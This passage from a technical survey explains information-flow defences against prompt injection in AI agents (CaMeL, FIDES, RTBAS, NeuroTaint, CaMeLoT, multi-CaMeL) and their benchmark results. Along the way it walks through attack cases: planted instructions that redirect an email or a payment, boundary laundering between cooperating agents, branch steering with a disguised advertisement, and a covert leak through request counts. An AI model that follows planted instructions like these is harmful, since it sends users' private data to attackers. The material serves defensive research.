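Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in the pattern. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he hadn't known about it. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and an instruction in the notes could make it return an attacker's address, so that the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan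 hasn't changed.

### Bob's document in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built to close this gap, keeps the two models and adds labels to the values that pass between them. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches capabilities to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's request would go through these steps:

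1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that finds the notes, extracts a document name and an email address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the search and labels the notes with their source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and the address. The program requires the second value to have the form of an email address. Both values inherit the labels of the notes.
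4. The interpreter fetches the document. The result carries the document's own restrictions as well as the labels of the name that selected it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the recipient. If the user's policies already treat Bob's address as trusted and Bob may read the document, the interpreter sends it. Otherwise it can ask the user.

If an attacker had changed the address in the notes, the program would run the same way until step 5, where the policy would block it from sending the document to an unknown recipient. An attacker who changed the document's name instead might get the wrong file sent to Bob, provided Bob was allowed to read it, because the policy can't check what Bob asked for.

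CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps in a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy request, correct tool descriptions and a bug-free interpreter. Protecting the data values also depends on the policies.

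This design is less flexible because the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before the tool has produced any. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the original system's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. It also estimates that reading ten emails through the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds, but the estimate is based on GPT-4's published speed, so it is a poor guide to current models. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it could be a small model running on the user's own computer, which could save money or protect privacy.

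Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that does not just add more AI. But "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved".

### FIDES and labels on the conversation

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the normal agent loop instead of having the model write a whole program in advance. Every message, tool result and argument carries an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data.

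When FIDES combines data, it joins the labels and keeps the stricter restriction of each kind. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Ordinary code checks the labels just before each tool call. A policy can require that no untrusted text influenced a consequential call and that every recipient is permitted to read the data. A developer can also apply these rules to individual arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body.

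FIDES limits label creep by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The main model can also read the variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

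Some tasks require the model to learn something from untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and then show the main model only that answer. The email's sender can still cause the agent to create an event, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the inbox. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

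The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. It requires that if a fixed sequence of tool calls is run on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the results look the same to someone who can see only public data. Because the sequence is fixed, the definition does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of sequence. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid publicly visible actions after the agent had read anything secret.

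They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Blanket labels, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

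With checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. Without them, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Hiding data recovered some of the usefulness lost to blanket labels, about 8 percentage points on average and 16 with o1, a stronger model that handled the variables better. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably complete more tasks.

The security result follows partly from how the researchers set up the test. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks used. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use. The researchers also reviewed the attacks AgentDojo reported as successful and excluded, among others, those that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. They did not test the yes-or-no mechanism because few tasks needed it, so its effect on usefulness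 is unmeasured.

Some failures were correct refusals. Around 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent reads, such as a file whose instructions it should follow, and FIDES is meant to stop a payment in such cases. Another banking task succeeded by relying on data that an outsider could control. The agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it did so because the amount was high. The transaction's description stayed hidden, but the amount counted as trusted, even though in a real bank the sender chooses it.

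### RTBAS and selective labels

Another way to limit label creep is to identify which parts of the conversation matter for the next step. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the conversation into labelled regions. Before the agent acts, a screener picks out the relevant regions, and RTBAS joins only their labels. It then removes every region whose label is stricter than this combined label from the text that the model receives. If the resulting tool call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

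The removal step makes this safe. If the screener wrongly ignores a malicious email, the model doesn't receive it and can't follow its instructions. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the next call carries an untrusted label. A mistake can therefore cause a failed task or an unnecessary question, but according to Zhong and colleagues it cannot break the policy.

The first of the two screeners prompts a language model to identify which regions matter. The second runs a small open model and measures how strongly its attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, links each region to the output. A small neural network then uses those measurements to decide whether each region matters, and was right 81% of the time in testing.

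On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies. One attack got past the labels because it was in text that the researchers had marked as trusted. During attacks, the agent's task completion rate was less than 1% lower than an undefended agent's with the language-model screener and 3% lower with the attention screener. Without attacks, it was 10% and 7.4% lower, respectively. The attention screener's results may be somewhat inflated because the researchers trained it on 40 AgentDojo cases.

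Completion fell much more in the Slack tasks than on average, to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the other. Many of those tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it, so the untrusted text is relevant and no screener can remove it. In the tests, RTBAS skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user, who might have approved some. In the banking tasks, it roughly doubled the cost per task, from 1.5 to about 3 cents, and the running time, from 4.4 to between 8.7 and 9.7 seconds.

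### Tracing influence after the fact

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a system that, after an agent has acted, searches its logs for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool call. Because NeuroTaint doesn't try to block calls as they happen, it can use evidence that would be too slow to gather or too uncertain for a live check.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and later retrieved. It saves this graph between sessions, so text that comes back from memory keeps its origin. For each sensitive call, it then looks for increasingly indirect evidence:

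1. It searches the call's arguments for a unique marker that it had added to the untrusted text, and for shared passages.
2. It compares meanings. It converts the source and the argument into embeddings and normally reports a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.60. It also compares long pages piece by piece, because one malicious paragraph barely affects the meaning of a whole page.
3. If it finds no match, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. A "no" suggests that the text influenced the decision.

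The last step covers the cancelled hotel booking, where nothing was copied. But it relies on another model's judgement about what would have happened, so NeuroTaint can provide evidence of influence but can't guarantee it.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own collection of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow of untrusted data. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while their version of FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. Most of the flows NeuroTaint missed involved text that the agent had reworded several times or recalled from memory. NeuroTaint's analysis took about a quarter of a second per run.

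The comparison with FIDES is of limited use because the baseline differs from the system Costa and colleagues describe. The baseline treated a path between two tools as evidence of a flow. FIDES labels any call the model makes after reading untrusted text, so it should block a redirected call even if the call copies nothing. The baseline also raised no alarms in four frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses, and this suggests a problem with the set-up. On two older benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, the systems scored almost the same.

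NeuroTaint is more useful for investigating incidents. Its graph could show which web page or ticket led to a malicious command recorded in a server's log, but only if the operator had kept complete logs, including the agent's intermediate reasoning.

| System | When it acts | What it guarantees | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Before the planner could read untrusted text | Untrusted text cannot choose a tool | The separation between the models |
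| CaMeL | While the plan runs, before each tool call | The agent follows a plan based on trusted information, and values obey the policies | The request, the labels and the policies |
| FIDES | Before each tool call | No forbidden explicit flows | The labels and the policies |
| RTBAS | Before the model reads the conversation, and again before each tool call | Calls that break the policy need the user's approval | The labels, the policies and the user's decision |
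| NeuroTaint | After the run | Nothing, but it finds most flows in its own benchmark | The logs and the list of sources and sinks |

### CaMeL in 2026

CaMeL checks its policies while the plan runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the first tool call. It converts the plan into a map of all the paths execution could take and labels each value by origin. A model checker then searches the map exhaustively for a path that breaks a policy.

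In one example, a plan reads a Slack channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in the messages, and sends him a direct message. The address inherits its label from the messages and the quarantined model, so a rule that requires a trusted recipient rejects the plan before any of it runs. The model checker returns the path that violates the rule, which the privileged model can use to write a better plan.

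CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring the response team's approval before a computer is isolated from the network. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether a particular person may read a file, still can't be checked until the plan runs. The map also allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

A larger problem appears when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent then included the summary in a written request to a notification agent.

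The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans. But the notification agent treats the coordinator's messages as user requests, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan. Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

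They also prove that in any system where one agent calls another as a tool, some user request will let untrusted text shape another agent's plan if at least one tool returns untrusted text and agents can include results in their messages to one another. The proof does not show how often this happens.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The notification agent would receive the trusted instruction "send this summary to Julie", and the summary would be stored in a variable that the agent's privileged model can't read.

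The evaluation used a version of AgentDojo converted to test several agents, with 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering.

These averages come mostly from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can hardly measure what CaMeL adds to a recent model. CaMeL could still help recent models, because Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded against recent Claude models in nearly every coding scenario. Testing CaMeL properly would require attacks designed against it, but Peters-Gill and colleagues used the benchmark's fixed attacks.

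CaMeL makes agents less useful, but the loss is shrinking as models get better at writing plans for data they haven't read. On 112 industrial tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across the models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies in all these tests, so the figures don't include losses from tasks that the policies would have blocked. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL.

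Agents that operate a computer through its screen fit the design less well, since they have to look at untrusted content to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a plan with many branches in advance, and another model examines the screen to choose between them. With this system, larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent takes an existing branch and clicks the advertisement. Control-flow integrity does not prevent this attack, which the paper calls branch steering.

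### What correct labels still miss

Labels control what goes into a tool call, but not what the tool does with it. Markdownify, the MCP server from an earlier section that converts web pages, would fetch internal addresses. If a user asked an agent to convert a page whose address was in a file, CaMeL would correctly label the address as untrusted. But a policy author could easily allow the conversion anyway, because it looks like a harmless way to read a page.

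The survey in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found that about a third of the tools it covered provided access to the web, databases, files or a terminal. These tools appeared in servers for many different purposes, so a server's purpose is not a reliable guide to whether its tools provide such access.

Data can also lose its label when it passes through a tool. Zhong and colleagues describe a message tool that is allowed to handle private data and another tool that returns sent messages as public. An agent could send the user a private note and read it back without its private label. The Git and filesystem servers had a similar gap, because a configuration file on disk normally doesn't record whose text an agent wrote into it.

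The table estimates how these designs would have affected chains from earlier sections. It is a judgement based on the designs, not on tests.

| Chain | Would labels or a fixed plan have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Extra command in the cloud server's tool call | Yes, if the plan fixed the command before the agent read the planted file |
| Semantic Kernel's hotel search | Not if the attacker is the user; otherwise only if a policy treats a search as sensitive |
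| TicketOracle's planted review | Yes, because the review could not add a request to the plan |
| EchoLeak | Only if displaying a reply counts as a sensitive operation |
| GitHub Copilot's approval setting | Yes, but blanket labels would also block much ordinary editing |
| GitSpawn and Plugin4Shell | No, because neither attack goes through the model |

Data tracking can miss a leak if its list of sinks leaves out replies to the user. In EchoLeak, Copilot's reply carried the data out. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless in their tests, although they note that a developer can check them as well.

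All the preventive systems also treat the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker can get a user to paste in a hostile prompt, as an Anthropic researcher did in the exercise described earlier. They suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, which brings back the kind of filter these systems were meant to replace.

Somebody also has to write and update the policies. A large company may have hundreds of tools, each with its own rules, and Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules to build up. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system and is nervous about any defence that requires ordinary users to think about policies.

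Even perfect policies leave some information exposed. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number. The website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even though the requests contain nothing secret. Errors and delays can reveal secrets in the same way. An operator can limit the number of repetitions or combine the requests, though this slows the agent somewhat.

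Misleading content is harder to prevent because the agent may not take any forbidden action. For example, an instruction in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will deliver to the right person with the right labels. A policy could require every part of a message to come from trusted text, but then the agent could not summarise strangers' emails.

When a policy doesn't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. CaMeL would do this for Bob's document if his address were new, and most such questions would concern honest requests. RTBAS reduces the number of questions. In a test of 37 tasks involving private data, its language-model screener asked unnecessarily in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for a system that asked before every call. In 11% of cases, it also left out, without asking, private data that the task needed. Willison notes that even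 cautious people approve things they shouldn't when they are tired, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. The agent could at least make the question easier to answer by using the label to show where the address came from, next to the address.
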